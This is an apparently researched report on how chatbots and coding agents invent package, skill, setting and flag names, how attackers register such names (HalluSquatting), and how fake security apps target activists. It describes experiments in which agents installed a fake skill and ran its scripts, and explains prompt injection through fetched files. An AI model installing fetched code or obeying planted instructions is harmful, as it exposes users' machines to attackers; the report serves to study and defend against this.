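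The researchers used OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to try to install 14 skills ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, or 91%, the assistant chose a short name that didn't belong to any existing skill. The researchers had picked skills whose names they expected to cause trouble, so this rate doesn't apply to ClawHub as a whole. More worryingly, OpenClaw failed in all 40 attempts to install the marketplace's second most downloaded skill, across four different models, and 38 of those attempts produced the same unregistered name.

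This error has a different cause from the wrong owners on GitHub. ClawHub supplies a file of installation instructions that the assistant reads with every request, and something in that file seems to make models misread part of the skill's name. When the researchers asked six chatbots for the install command without the file, none made that mistake, although some invented other commands. Correcting the file might therefore help more than retraining the models.

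For other skills, the assistant put the display name into lower case and joined the words with hyphens, which is a reasonable guess that a person might well make. The marketplace is as much at fault as the model, because it gives each skill two unrelated names.

The researchers tested the full attack ten times for each combination of assistant, model and attack type. The success rate was 100% for most combinations and 40% for the lowest, which was OpenClaw using GPT-5.4 Codex. That model installed the fake skill all ten times but read its scripts first and sometimes refused to run them. The Claude models ran the same scripts without objecting.

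The researchers kept the harmful version of the skill on their own machine, so the marketplace's security checks never examined it. Such checks may be easy to evade, though. According to The Hacker News, in June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several marketplaces' scanners in under an hour.

### When no person sees the name first

An agent can invent a name, fetch whatever is there and act on it within a single request, whereas someone who pastes an install command or opens a link has at least one chance to look at the name. Gemini CLI and Cline read the project's introductory file on their own after cloning the project, so the attack could succeed without the user typing anything further. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed one more ordinary request, such as a question about how to run the project.

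A fetched file can also be dangerous when it contains only plain text. An agent reads text to decide what to do next, and it may follow instructions that a stranger has put there, an attack known as prompt injection. Because the agent already has permission to run commands, the file doesn't need to contain a program that starts by itself.

Most coding agents ask the user before running a command by default, but many have a mode that skips this step. The Hacker News advises against using that mode on anything an agent has fetched. Some products also run certain commands without asking in their normal settings, as Cline did in the tests.

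Asking the user to approve the agent's command protects them less than it seems to, because someone who asked for a project by name alone probably doesn't know who owns it and so can't tell whether the command uses the right account. The approval prompt would be more useful if it also showed the account's age and the project's star count, since a new fake would have few stars.

Spira and colleagues warn that a single registered name could give an attacker a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Their experiments measured how often an assistant mistakes the fake for the real project when somebody asks for it, but not how many people ask, which would determine the size of any botnet. The 237 repositories that mentioned react-codeshift led to only a few downloads a day. A trending project might attract far more requests, but nobody has published a count. The paper reports no victims outside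 the laboratory.

Unit 42 considers agents the most serious target for phantom domains as well. A person who lands on a phishing page still has to type a password, while an agent might send data to the address or follow instructions it finds there without asking anyone. The argument is plausible, but none of Unit 42's cases involved an agent.

### How the vendors responded

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies between February and May 2026. Most replied that their programs for reported flaws didn't cover the problem. GitHub wrote that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behavior, and that the risk came from the assistants. Cursor's program excludes cases where someone asks the AI to clone an untrusted repository. Anthropic pointed out that the tested assistants were other companies' products and referred the researchers to a separate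 address for problems with models. They had received no reply from that address when the paper came out. OpenClaw holds users responsible for harmful skills they install.

These replies mainly concern who qualifies for a reward, so the companies may still act. But in their replies, GitHub leaves the problem to the makers of assistants, and Anthropic leaves it to other companies' products. OpenClaw's argument is the weakest, because the user in these experiments had asked for a different skill and never chose to trust the fake one.

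A few replies were more encouraging. Google filed a bug report but didn't promise a fix, and Cline said it would consider adding warnings. ClawHub agreed that invented skill names were a risk and was considering reserving the most likely names and requiring assistants to look up a skill before installing it.

ClawHub has since changed how installation works. During the experiments, a skill's short name was enough, but OpenClaw's *CLI*, the documentation for its command-line tool as of July 2026, gives an install command that also includes the owner's name. An attacker can therefore no longer rely on registering an invented short name and waiting. However, an assistant must now get the owner right too, which the coding assistants failed to do on GitHub. ClawHub's search results show each skill's owner, which should help, but popularity only slightly affects their order, so the best-known skill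 won't necessarily come first.

OpenClaw now also requires a person to approve shell commands whose effect is unclear, according to its release notes. Under the procedure in OpenClaw's *namespace claims*, a project can now ask staff to review, hide or transfer a misleading name on ClawHub. That procedure depends on someone noticing the fake, so it is more likely to shorten an attack than to prevent it.

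According to The Hacker News, newer safety checks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI inspect what an agent has read or is about to do, which reduces the risk without removing it. None of the other companies appears to have announced a fix for HalluSquatting since July. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on current versions of the assistants either, and the published success rates may already be out of date, since Cursor CLI improved between January and April.

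## Invented menu options, settings and command flags

Attackers can't register an invented setting, but it can still mislead the person who follows the advice. The product may reject the unknown name or accept it without warning. The most detailed evidence on how often chatbots get such steps wrong comes from old models.

### Wrong steps in security advice

In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash and colleagues asked 900 security questions, and experts graded GPT-4's answers. The answers were fully accurate for 69% of the how-to questions and 76% of the factual ones. They were fully accurate, thorough and relevant for 44% of the questions about specific products and 60% of the others. The second gap is larger but harder to interpret, because an answer that left something out could fall short even if it contained no false steps.

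The most common content error was a wrong or incomplete step through a product's menus or screens, which the graders recorded 169 times. Some of these steps were only incomplete, so the number of invented menu options must be smaller. The graders also recorded 260 cases of a communication fault they call LLM-splaining.

The percentages apply only to GPT-4. Prakash and colleagues also tested Gemini and Llama 3, but graded them on just 172 questions, all of which GPT-4 had answered imperfectly. Those results can't show which model was best, because the other two weren't graded on the questions that GPT-4 answered perfectly.

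*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 270 requests for advice from real users, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request ten times at its default settings, which included web search for the three commercial models. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10 on 98% of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%. The two open models did worse, with Qwen 3 reaching that average on 77% and Llama 4 on 47%.

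The commercial models' scores are encouraging, but they don't measure how often a menu step was wrong. Language models graded the answers against checklists of what a correct answer should cover, and a score of 7 means "good but improvable". An answer could probably earn a 7 and still direct the user to a switch that doesn't exist. The graders also tended to favor particular models, in some cases their own, so the researchers averaged the scores from three graders.

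Factual errors were the most common problem in the low-scoring answers that Kim and colleagues read themselves, especially when a question depended on one precise fact. For example, one answer from Llama 4 was that Google Workspace, Google's service for organizations, can automatically delete inactive users' accounts. This is wrong, according to Google's guide. An administrator who believed it might leave a former employee's account open for years.

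Llama 4 was also the most consistent of the five models. It gave compatible answers across the ten runs for 97% of the prompts. As with package names, repeating the question would rarely have exposed a mistake.

Nobody seems to have published a recent test of the steps chatbots give for changing settings on phones or in messengers such as Signal and WhatsApp. Researchers could run a simple test by asking for the steps, following them on a phone with the stated software version, and recording where they stop working. Both the results and the instructions would go out of date quickly.

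### Invented, outdated or real after all

One of the wrong steps in the 900-question study was to open "Preferences" in Safari. Apple renamed that menu item "Settings" in 2022 with macOS Ventura, so the step is outdated rather than invented. It probably does little harm, because "Settings" is in the same place and most people will guess that it is the same thing.

Another answer made the reverse error, claiming that AVG Mobile Security for iOS, a real product, does not exist. The model may have overgeneralized from the fact that an iPhone security app can't work like an antivirus program on a PC, because Apple doesn't let one app scan another.

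The graders also found answers that credited antivirus programs with features the programs don't have. These errors may be harder to notice than a wrong menu step. If a chatbot says that a program blocks a certain threat automatically, the user has no setting to look for and so no reason to notice that the feature doesn't exist.

A user who can't find a switch that a chatbot described usually can't tell why it's missing. The maker may have renamed the switch, moved it, restricted it to newer phones or never offered it. Documentation for earlier versions can often settle the question. A chatbot with a search tool can replace an outdated step with the current one, but it can't find a correct step for a feature that never existed.

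### Loud and silent failure

NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, which covers the 900-question study and the later one on abuse survivors' questions, proposes judging advice by asking "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" When the advice involves an invented setting, the product may reject the instruction and show an error (a loud failure), or the instruction may appear to work while the protection stays off (a silent failure). Althoubi (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents' actions in *Look Before You Leap*, and points out that attempts at repair usually begin only after someone sees an error.

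The OpenSSH server, which lets administrators log in to remote computers, won't start if its configuration file contains an unknown option. The file is plain text with one option per line, and OpenBSD's official manual page, *sshd_config*, lists the valid ones. cPanel's *SSH won't start bad configuration options* describes a user whose server wouldn't start because they had accidentally typed a space in the middle of `PasswordAuthentication`. An option invented by a chatbot would have the same effect.

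Tor, a program that hides where a user's internet traffic comes from, is just as strict. A log in Tor Project's *"Unknown option ''" log message is confusing* shows Tor reading a configuration file and stopping at an option it doesn't recognize. The error message could be clearer, but the user at least knows that Tor isn't running.

An invented setting can also cause trouble when it makes a program fail visibly. An administrator who adds a bad line and restarts OpenSSH on a remote server may find that nobody can open a new connection to fix it. OpenSSH and Tor can both check a configuration file without putting it into use. The OpenSSH command is `sshd -t`, and Tor Project's *Tor Manual* lists the flag `--verify-config`.

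These checks catch options that don't exist, but a real option can also fail silently. According to OpenBSD, OpenSSH normally uses the first value it finds for each option. Suppose the configuration file already contains `PasswordAuthentication yes` near the top, and a chatbot tells the administrator to add `PasswordAuthentication no` at the end. The new line is valid, so the server starts normally but still accepts passwords. The same advice to add a line at the end can work for Tor, which warns in the same log that one option appears twice and that it will ignore all but the last value.

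Firefox lets users add preferences that it doesn't recognize. If a user searches its advanced settings page, about:config, for the name of a preference that doesn't exist, the page offers to create it, according to Mozilla's *Configuration Editor for Firefox*. *Change or reset an advanced setting in Firefox* demonstrates this with the made-up name an.example.preference.

Suppose a chatbot invents a Firefox preference that supposedly stops websites from identifying the browser. The user pastes the name into the search box, chooses "Boolean" and clicks the button to add it. Firefox stores the preference and sets it to true. The new entry looks much like a real setting that the user has changed, but Firefox never uses it, so websites can identify the browser as easily as before. O'Reilly's *Firefox Basics*, an old guide, warned readers to type carefully when adding preferences because "there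 is no syntax checking".

Firefox can't simply refuse unknown names, because some genuine preferences don't appear on the page until the user creates them. The button next to a preference isn't a reliable sign of whether it is built in. A preference that the user added has a Delete button, and a built-in one that the user changed normally has a Reset button, but Mozilla notes that some preferences the user never added also have a Delete button. Testing the effect of a setting is safer. In the OpenSSH example, the user would try to log in with a password and check that the server refuses.

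When a security setting doesn't work, a silent failure can be worse than an obvious one. Someone whose copy of Tor won't start can wait or ask for help before visiting a dangerous site, but someone who has just set an invented Firefox preference to true sees no error and so has no reason to wait.

Silent failures also last longer. An error message usually leads to a correction the same day, but a useless preference can sit in a browser for years, even after the chatbot stops recommending it. Few people will report it, because they don't know anything is wrong. Complaints and error logs therefore probably include too many of the harmless invented settings and too few of the dangerous ones.

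Phone menus fall in between. The user can't turn on a switch that doesn't exist, but the phone doesn't display an error. Because menus differ between manufacturers and software versions, the user may conclude that the phone is too old or that the switch has moved.

### Flags in commands

Most command-line programs reject a long flag they don't recognize. Single-letter flags are riskier because the letter may already have another meaning. For example, the download tool curl uses `-o` to set the file where it saves the download, while wget, another download tool, uses it to set the file for its log messages. If a model writes a wget command with curl's meaning of `-o`, the command runs without an error, but the file the user asked for contains the log.

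There is little evidence on how often models invent flags. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that 35.9% of the commands an AI agent wrote during security tests were invalid. The causes included invented parameters, missing mandatory options and tools with complicated syntax, so the share with invented flags was lower than 35.9%, perhaps much lower.

Althoubi built a checker that looks up each flag in a program's help text and manual before the command runs. In a test on 9,930 commands, four-fifths of them deliberately broken, the checker caught 91.6% of the invalid flags but also raised false alarms on 10% of the valid commands. In all 198 false alarms, the program accepted the flag, but the checker had failed to extract it from the documentation. A user who searches a manual for a real flag and doesn't find it could likewise dismiss it as invented.

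Althoubi then set the checker to ignore the most ambiguous kind of flag, a single dash followed by several letters. This cut the false alarms to 7%. The detection rate didn't fall, but it couldn't have, because none of the invalid flags in the test were of that kind. The change might let through some real mistakes by models.

The invalid flags came from altering real commands, so the experiment doesn't show how often models invent flags. The checker also wouldn't have caught the wget mistake, because it tests whether a flag exists, not whether it does what the user wanted.

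### Functions and parameters in generated code

Models invent functions, which are named operations a program can call, and parameters, which are the values a function takes. One model used CountVectorizer, a word-counting tool in the Python library scikit-learn, with a parameter called `punctuation_pattern`. That parameter does not exist, but it looks plausible because there is a real one called `token_pattern`. Python stops with an error in this case. Some other functions accept any extra parameter and may ignore those they don't use, so the same mistake can produce no error.

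The example comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026), which tested six older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on three sets of Python tasks. The abstract reports that 8.1–40% of responses used library features that don't exist, but these seem to be percentages of failed responses, not of all responses. The 8.1% matches GPT-4's result on one set of tasks in a table that covers only failed responses.

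For the three small models, the paper also gives the share of all answers, which ranged from 5.4% to 22.2%. For GPT-4, that share has to be calculated. On BigCodeBench, the set that covers the most libraries, 20.4% of GPT-4's answers failed to run, and 36.6% of those failures involved a supposedly nonexistent feature, which works out to about 7.5% of all its answers.

Even 7.5% probably overstates how often GPT-4 invented something. Miranda-Pena and colleagues counted four types of Python error, one of which also occurs when code passes the wrong kind of data to a real function. They examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each of three sets of tasks, and attributed only 6% to 15% to the definitions in the library. A larger share came from mistakes in tracking how data changes as a program runs. On two of the sets, about a third came from task descriptions that didn't make clear what the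 code should accept or return.

The study was mainly about static analysis, which means inspecting code without running it. Existing tools caught between 14% and 85% of the supposed inventions, depending on the model and the tasks. The researchers estimate from the hand-checked sample that even an ideal tool would catch at most 77% on the most favorable set and 48.5% on BigCodeBench.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, separated outdated code from invented code. They collected 270 changes that popular Python libraries had made since December 2023, then gave 11 older models a description of each change and asked them to write an example using it. Of the examples that made some use of the change, 42.55% ran. Adding the full documentation to the prompt raised this to 66.36%.

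When the researchers then told the models to reason step by step and check their own work, 195 of the 2,970 answers still made no use of the change. In 42.1% of those failures the model ignored the new information, and in another 16.4% it used only the old function. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 mini classified the failures, and its labels matched the researchers' in 45 of the 50 cases they checked.

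The paper's tables show that when a library had added a new function, the model failed to use it in 19 of 1,067 attempts. In 63% of those failures it invented a different function, which comes to 12 invented functions, or about 1% of all attempts.

Another 781 answers used the change in some way but failed to run. Of those, 26.6% had wrong parameters, or about 7% of all the answers. This category includes missing and misplaced parameters as well as invented ones. In a related error, GPT-4o mini set a function in the SciPy library to use a rule called "genz-malek". The name is one letter off SciPy's real "genz-malik" rule, though Ashik and colleagues present it as an invented rule.

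These studies used old models that wrote code without running it. Coding agents now run their code and correct many of the errors they see, so users should encounter fewer errors than the studies reported. But running the code doesn't expose an invented parameter that a function ignores, because no error appears.

### Looking for the missing feature

People act on invented features. The music website Soundslice has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back. The founder's account, *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025), describes how screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in the scanner's error logs. The screenshots contained guitar tablature typed in ordinary characters, which the scanner wasn't designed to read.

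Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT and it gave instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played. Soundslice had never offered this feature. The company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the feature instead. Holovaty mentions a steady stream of new users who had received the false advice but gives no number. He had mixed feelings about developing a feature in response to misinformation.

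His decision made the false instruction correct. Anyone testing that advice today would need to know when Soundslice added the feature to recognize that ChatGPT had originally made it up. Churilov had to compare dates for the same reason, because some invented package names later became real packages.

An attacker could exploit the same kind of demand, although this is an inference and no published case seems to show it. If a chatbot tells someone that her messenger has a setting that detects spyware, she may fail to find it, assume that it's a separate download, and search for an app or plugin. Her search could lead her to a fake that promises spyware detection, even if its maker never saw the chatbot's answer, because a search doesn't require an exact name. Spyware makers already offer such fakes, including ProSpy's fake plugin for Signal, but nothing indicates that a chatbot sent anyone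 to it.

Most people would probably give up before getting that far, and some would find a genuine product. Others might have searched for such an app without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot's answer would matter most to someone who would otherwise have been suspicious, because she now believes the feature is real and may think the fake is what she needs to get it. Soundslice's users created accounts and uploaded files, but they were dealing with a legitimate company that the chatbot had named.

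Researchers could measure how often people take the extra step by giving volunteers instructions that include a nonexistent switch and recording whether they stop, change another setting or look for an app. Messaging app companies may already have some evidence, since people who can't find a switch they were told about are likely to search the help pages or write to customer support.

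## Fake security apps used against people under state surveillance

In June 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found an Android spyware app called Signal Encryption Plugin. The messenger Signal already encrypts every message and offers no such add-on. ESET (2025) announced this discovery and a second one on 2 October, and named the two spyware families ProSpy and ToSpy. Both seemed to target people in the United Arab Emirates.

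In 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, someone was offering Syrian activists a fake encryption tool for Skype. A language model could easily invent the name of a tool like this, but people can also do so without one.

### From the download page to the stolen files

Two websites offered the plugin. According to ESET, it came only as an Android file that users had to sideload after allowing installation from unknown sources. One of the web addresses contained "ae", the country code of the United Arab Emirates, which is partly why ESET thinks the operators were targeting people living there.

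When the user opened the plugin, it asked for access to contacts, text messages and files, as a real messaging add-on might. If she agreed, it started copying data before she pressed the "Enable" button. Pressing the button opened the genuine Signal app, or Signal's website if she didn't have the app. The plugin then changed its name and icon on the home screen to "Play Services", and tapping the new icon opened the information page of the real Google Play Services. A user who became suspicious would no longer find the plugin under its old name, and she might hesitate to delete what looked like part of Android.

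ProSpy stole contacts, stored text messages, a list of installed apps, and files such as documents, photos and recordings. ESET doesn't list Signal conversations among the stolen data, and Android normally prevents one app from reading another's private storage. The theft can still do harm, because a journalist's contacts may include her sources, and a document she received over Signal is exposed once she saves it to the phone's shared storage.

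ProSpy also posed as "ToTok Pro", a supposedly improved version of ToTok, a messaging and calling app from the Emirates. ToSpy posed as ToTok itself and looked for ToTok's backup files, which suggests its operators wanted old conversations. If the genuine ToTok was on the phone, the fake displayed a message about checking for updates and then opened the real app, so the user could chat as usual. One of ToSpy's download sites imitated Samsung's app store. ESET doesn't know how people received the link to it.

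### Who sent the links

ESET couldn't establish who ran either campaign. *Beyond BITTER* (2026), from another security company, Lookout, treats ProSpy and ToSpy as one family and traces it to an operation that has run since at least 2022. Lookout believes the operation is the work of hackers for hire with links to BITTER, a group with suspected ties to the Indian government. One domain that distributed ProSpy shares a technical fingerprint with a server that BITTER's malware used in 2022, and ProSpy's code has a similar structure to that malware's. Lookout has moderate confidence in the link to BITTER and doesn't know who paid for the operation.

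The attackers approached people individually, using fake profiles on networks such as LinkedIn or posing as Apple support staff in messages, and pressed them to open a link. iPhone users got a fake login page, and Android users probably got ProSpy. In one example, a link disguised as a video call invitation opened a page with a prompt to update ToTok, and the next page automatically started downloading the spyware.

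The ProSpy campaign continued for months after ESET exposed it on 2 October 2025. Lookout lists 14 samples in its table, though it mentions only 11 in its text, and the latest is from 15 March 2026. The last sample called Signal Encryption Plugin is dated the day of ESET's announcement, and the four later ones pose as ToTok Pro or "Botim Pro", named after another messaging app. The operators may have dropped the Signal disguise because of the publicity, but with so few later samples, this could be chance.

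Access Now, a digital rights organization whose helpline brought the case to Lookout, names the Egyptian journalist Mostafa Al-A'sar and the opposition politician Ahmed Eltantawy, both former political prisoners, as targets of the wider operation. In 2023 and 2024, the attackers tried to get into their Apple and Google accounts. Al-A'sar entered his password on a fake page but stopped when he received a login notification that gave a distant place in Egypt as the location. Lookout refers to a compromised account in what seems to be the same incident, but Access Now, which investigated it, writes that the attackers got into neither man's accounts. Neither organization reports finding ProSpy on either man's phone.

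Access Now doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to name a government, but it notes that the login attempt seemed to come from Egypt and that researchers attribute earlier spyware attacks on Eltantawy to the Egyptian authorities. It is plausible that ProSpy has a state client, but this hasn't been proven.

### The same lure in 2012

The fake Skype tool dates from May 2012, when Nextgov's *Encryption tool infected Syrian activists’ computers with spyware* (2012) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had discovered it. A website offered a program called "Skype Encryption v2.1", with one button to encrypt and another to decrypt. After a short wait, the program displayed a message that the user's connections were now completely encrypted. It had encrypted nothing and had installed DarkComet, a remote-control program that could record keystrokes, steal passwords and capture webcam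 images. No antivirus product detected that version at the time.

By August, the same attackers were using a new lure, a fake security program called AntiHacker. Syrian activists had become more careful by then, and EFF describes a student group that posted photographs of people holding signs warning against malicious files. AntiHacker promised to protect against such files, but it too installed DarkComet. The warnings may even have helped the attackers, since people who have just learned they are targets are likely to look for protection.

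Other attackers altered a protective tool that already existed. Citizen Lab's *Iranian Anti-Censorship Software ‘Simurgh’ Circulated with Malicious Backdoor (Updated)* (2012) describes a doctored copy of Simurgh, a program that Iranians had used since 2009 to get around censorship. The copy installed a working Simurgh together with a program that recorded keystrokes. Anyone who looked up the name and tried the program would have found a real tool that worked. The genuine Simurgh runs without installation, so the installer was the one warning sign, but only to someone who knew the original.

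Simurgh's makers posted checksums, short codes computed from a file, so that users could compare their copy with the genuine one. They also changed the page that Simurgh opens at startup to warn people who might have the bad copy. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found an infected copy of Psiphon, another circumvention tool. It also worked, and the malware inside it contacted a server in Syria.

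### Fake VPNs, prayer apps and a text editor

Some operators invent companies to front their fake apps. Lookout (2025) reported in July that it had found new versions of DCHSpy, Android spyware that it attributes to MuddyWater, a group thought to belong to Iran's intelligence ministry. DCHSpy posed as two VPN services, Earth VPN and Comodo VPN. Telegram channels advertised them in English and Farsi alongside views hostile to the Iranian government, and one download page addressed activists and journalists. The supposed companies claimed to be in Romania and Canada, but their listed addresses and phone numbers belonged to unrelated businesses there. DCHSpy could collect WhatsApp data, text messages and the phone's location, take photographs, and record audio.

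A fake VPN like Earth VPN is harder to expose than the fake Signal plugin, because Signal can confirm that it offers no plugin, but nobody keeps a complete list of VPN companies. Someone who looked up Earth VPN could also have found a website with an address and a phone number.

*BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE* (2025), an advisory by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in five other countries, covers two spyware families used against Uyghurs, Tibetans and Taiwanese people. The agencies don't name the operators but judge that the stolen data would almost certainly be valuable to the Chinese state. One MOONSHINE app was disguised as a Uyghur-language audio Quran. BADBAZAAR's operators created TibetOne, an iPhone app about Tibetan culture, and a website for it. They apparently also commented on the site under false names, one of them similar to a known Tibetan protester's.

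The advisory lists just over 100 apps that the two campaigns had used as disguises in the previous two years. Only about eight are security, privacy or circumvention tools, including fakes of Signal, the circumvention tool Ultrasurf, a VPN and an app for detecting spyware. Most are apps such as keyboards, dictionaries, prayer apps, video editors and ordinary messengers. The operators offer whatever their targets are likely to install.

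A Uyghur text editor served the same purpose in March 2025. According to Citizen Lab's *Weaponized Words* (2025), senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, the largest body representing Uyghurs worldwide, received an email that seemed to come from a partner organization and asked them to test Uyghur software. The link led to an altered copy of UyghurEdit++, a genuine free editor. The copy sent details of the computer to a server, whose operator could then copy files or add more spying tools.

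Months earlier, in May and June 2024, the attackers had registered three domains that imitated the name of the editor's developer. Gmail put the email in the spam folder, and the recipients were already wary because Google had warned them about government-backed attacks earlier that month. Citizen Lab doesn't report any infected computers. It finds that the methods and targets match those of the Chinese government, but it doesn't conclusively attribute the attack.

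Iranian intelligence has used similar disguises on Windows. The Record describes an FBI alert from March 2026 about malware the intelligence ministry used against dissidents, journalists and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Handala Group Tied to Iranian Hack‑and‑Leak Operations, FBI Reveals* reports that some samples were disguised as WhatsApp, Telegram or the password manager KeePass, and that in at least one case the attackers pretended to be a messaging platform's support staff. The FBI thinks the attackers studied their targets first, because the malware seemed to suit each person's habits. One file name listed in VPN Central's *FBI says Iran-linked Handala hackers used Telegram as malware C2*, Telegram_Authenticator, suggests an extra layer of protection for a messenger, as the Signal plugin did.

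Ordinary criminals also invent protective tools, so a nonexistent security product doesn't prove that a spy agency is involved. In November 2026, the Russian security company Bi.Zone found more than 30 websites offering a secure "state VPN" with servers around the world. Kommersant's *Мошенники стали распространять вредоносные приложения под видом госVPN* ("Fraudsters have begun spreading malicious apps disguised as a state VPN") reports that no such service exists and that the apps could carry programs that steal money from bank accounts.

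### Why these users are exposed

Reporters Without Borders calls sideloading one of the most common ways for malware to get onto a phone. For some people it is also the only way to get a genuine app. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores in December 2019 over concerns that it was a surveillance tool, and ESET no longer found it in Huawei's store either. An Android user who wants the real ToTok may have to download it from a website and allow installation from unknown sources. Installing the fake ToTok requires the same steps, so she can't use Android's warning about unknown sources to tell the two apart.

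In July 2024, Apple removed a number of VPNs from its Russian App Store after the country's communications regulator demanded it. People who lose an app this way have to look for a replacement, either from a maker they don't know or outside the store.

Android's Advanced Protection Mode blocks sideloading, which would have prevented ProSpy from being installed. It would also block a genuine circumvention tool that is no longer in the app store, so the people who most need the protection may also have the strongest reason to leave it off.

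Censorship also keeps users away from a tool's official website. Simurgh was under one megabyte and ran from a USB stick, which made it convenient on slow connections and in internet cafés. Syrians later recommended it to each other and shared copies. Someone who gets a program from a friend may never visit the site where its makers post warnings and checksums.

Official stores are safer, but operators sometimes get malicious apps into them. TibetOne reached Apple's App Store in December 2021, and ESET found BADBAZAAR inside an app called Signal Plus Messenger on both Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. The stores have since removed these apps. The NCSC and its partners still recommend official stores, because their checks make the tactic less successful.

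People who use a small language have few software tools to choose from. Many common word processors lack standard support for Uyghur, and a member of the World Uyghur Congress told Citizen Lab that only a few people in the diaspora have the skill and motivation to write such software. The community knows and trusts these developers, so an attacker who copies one developer's program can exploit that trust. An attack also makes people afraid of the genuine program, and they can't easily switch to another one.

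Urgency makes people less likely to check an app carefully. Someone trying to reach her family during an attack, for example, is unlikely to check whether a VPN company's address in Romania is real. Lookout obtained four new DCHSpy samples about a week after Israel began its strikes on Iran in June 2025, when the Iranian government had cut off internet access. The file name of one sample mentioned Starlink, the satellite internet service reportedly available to Iranians. Lookout had already seen DCHSpy in a fake VPN in July 2024, although TechRadar's *Beware* dates the start of the campaign to that week in June 2025, when demand for VPNs was soaring. The operators therefore had the method ready before the war gave people a more pressing reason to fall for it.

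Long-term pressure has a similar effect. Staff of the World Uyghur Congress told Citizen Lab that heavy workloads and threats against them and their relatives in Xinjiang made them more vulnerable to digital attacks.

### Whether a language model supplied the name

None of the investigators' reports on ProSpy, ToSpy, DCHSpy, BADBAZAAR, MOONSHINE or the Uyghur editor describes a chatbot directing anyone to the spyware. Where the reports show how a link reached people, the operators had spread it themselves by email, in private messages, or in Telegram channels and Reddit forums. Operators who send links directly to chosen targets don't need a chatbot to recommend the app.

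At least one of ProSpy's download pages was also hard to find by accident. It had a random-looking address, and the site's main page showed little more than the word "Loading". Lookout thinks the operators were hiding the download page. Anyone trying to catch people who had heard of an app from a chatbot would want that page to be easy to find.

ToSpy cannot have originated with ChatGPT. Its operators registered one of their first domains in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and used the name of an existing app.

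The dates are less clear for the Signal plugin. ESET first saw the two websites in April and May 2025, but its list includes a file named signal-encryption-plugin.apk, which Lookout dates to August 2024. Both companies describe the file as a fake of ToTok Pro, so only its name links it to the plugin, and somebody may have renamed it later. If it had that name from the start, the name was in use at least eight months before ESET saw the websites. Chatbots were in wide use by either date, so one could have supplied the name. But the operators could have invented it without one, simply by combining the name of a well-known messenger with the word "encryption", as the attackers in Syria had done with Skype.

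The investigators' silence about chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots played no part, because investigators mostly study malicious files and servers, which rarely show what a victim read beforehand. ESET couldn't trace how four of the five ToTok Pro files it found had reached people. A chatbot could have recommended one of the fakes without ESET or Lookout seeing any sign of it.

A link between chatbots and spyware could take two forms. In one, an operator publishes spyware under a name that a model keeps inventing, or under a similar name. To show this, investigators would need model answers that predate the operator's first file or domain, as with packages. They would also need evidence from the operator, such as saved prompts or session logs like those found on the fake postal marketplace's server. To show that the invented name had harmed someone, they would also need evidence from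 a victim, such as a saved conversation or a record that she had reached the download page from a chatbot.

In the other form, the operator builds a convincing site, and a chatbot with a search tool finds it and passes it on to users, as Perplexity did with the fake Wells Fargo page. The model invents nothing, so reducing hallucinations wouldn't prevent this. This form seems more likely for BADBAZAAR than for ProSpy. TibetOne had a public website with approving comments, and accounts that seem to belong to the same operators advertised a doctored navigation app on Reddit. A search tool can read both, and the false comments could make the app look trustworthy to a chatbot as well as to a person.

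A current chatbot may have learned the Signal plugin's name from ESET's warning, so researchers would have to use older downloadable models, as with unused-imports. They would need to ask models released before August 2024 how to make Signal more secure. If those models often suggested an encryption plugin, it would at least be possible that the operators got the idea from one.

The second form is easier to test. ESET, Lookout and Citizen Lab publish the domains that distributed the spyware they found. Researchers could ask chatbots in Farsi, Arabic, Tibetan and Uyghur for a VPN, a keyboard or a secure messenger, and check the links in the answers against those domains. They would have to do this soon after a campaign becomes public, while its download pages are still online.

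## Checks between an invented name and an installation

The simplest way to check a package name is to look it up in the registry. A lookup just before installation adds little protection, because the install command already fails if the package doesn't exist, and a malicious package that does exist passes the check. A lookup is more useful before somebody copies the name into a tutorial or a skill file, where it could remain until an attacker registers it.

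### Why a lookup isn't enough

The name huggingface-cli would have passed a lookup from the day Lanyado uploaded the empty package. Even without an attacker, the wrong package can pass. The tabula-py package extracts tables from PDF files, and Python code that uses it begins with `import tabula`. PyPI also has an old, unrelated package called tabula, which formats tables. If a model suggests `pip install tabula` to a programmer who needs tabula-py, the installation succeeds and the program fails later, when it tries to read a PDF.

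The check can also reject correct code if a tool looks up an import name such as cv2 instead of the package name. The software in *Names Can Hurt* uses a table to translate 24 such import names into package names, but only if PyPI has no package under the import name. If it translated first and an attacker had registered the import name, it would check the genuine package while pip installed the attacker's.

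Whether a package exists can also be unclear. The 21 names that Churilov couldn't classify included malicious packages that PyPI had deleted, leaving no creation date, and a PyPI project that had no files.

### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Developers can also try to stop the model from writing the wrong name. Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to do this on two of the open models from their study.

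For retrieval, they built a database of 65,000 sentences about what PyPI's 20,000 most popular packages can do, and added to the prompt the five sentences closest to the user's question. For self-checking, they asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid and, if it rejected any, had it answer again without them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on about 560,000 answers from the study, after removing every answer with an invented name.

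| Remedy | Invented share of package names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented share of package names, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
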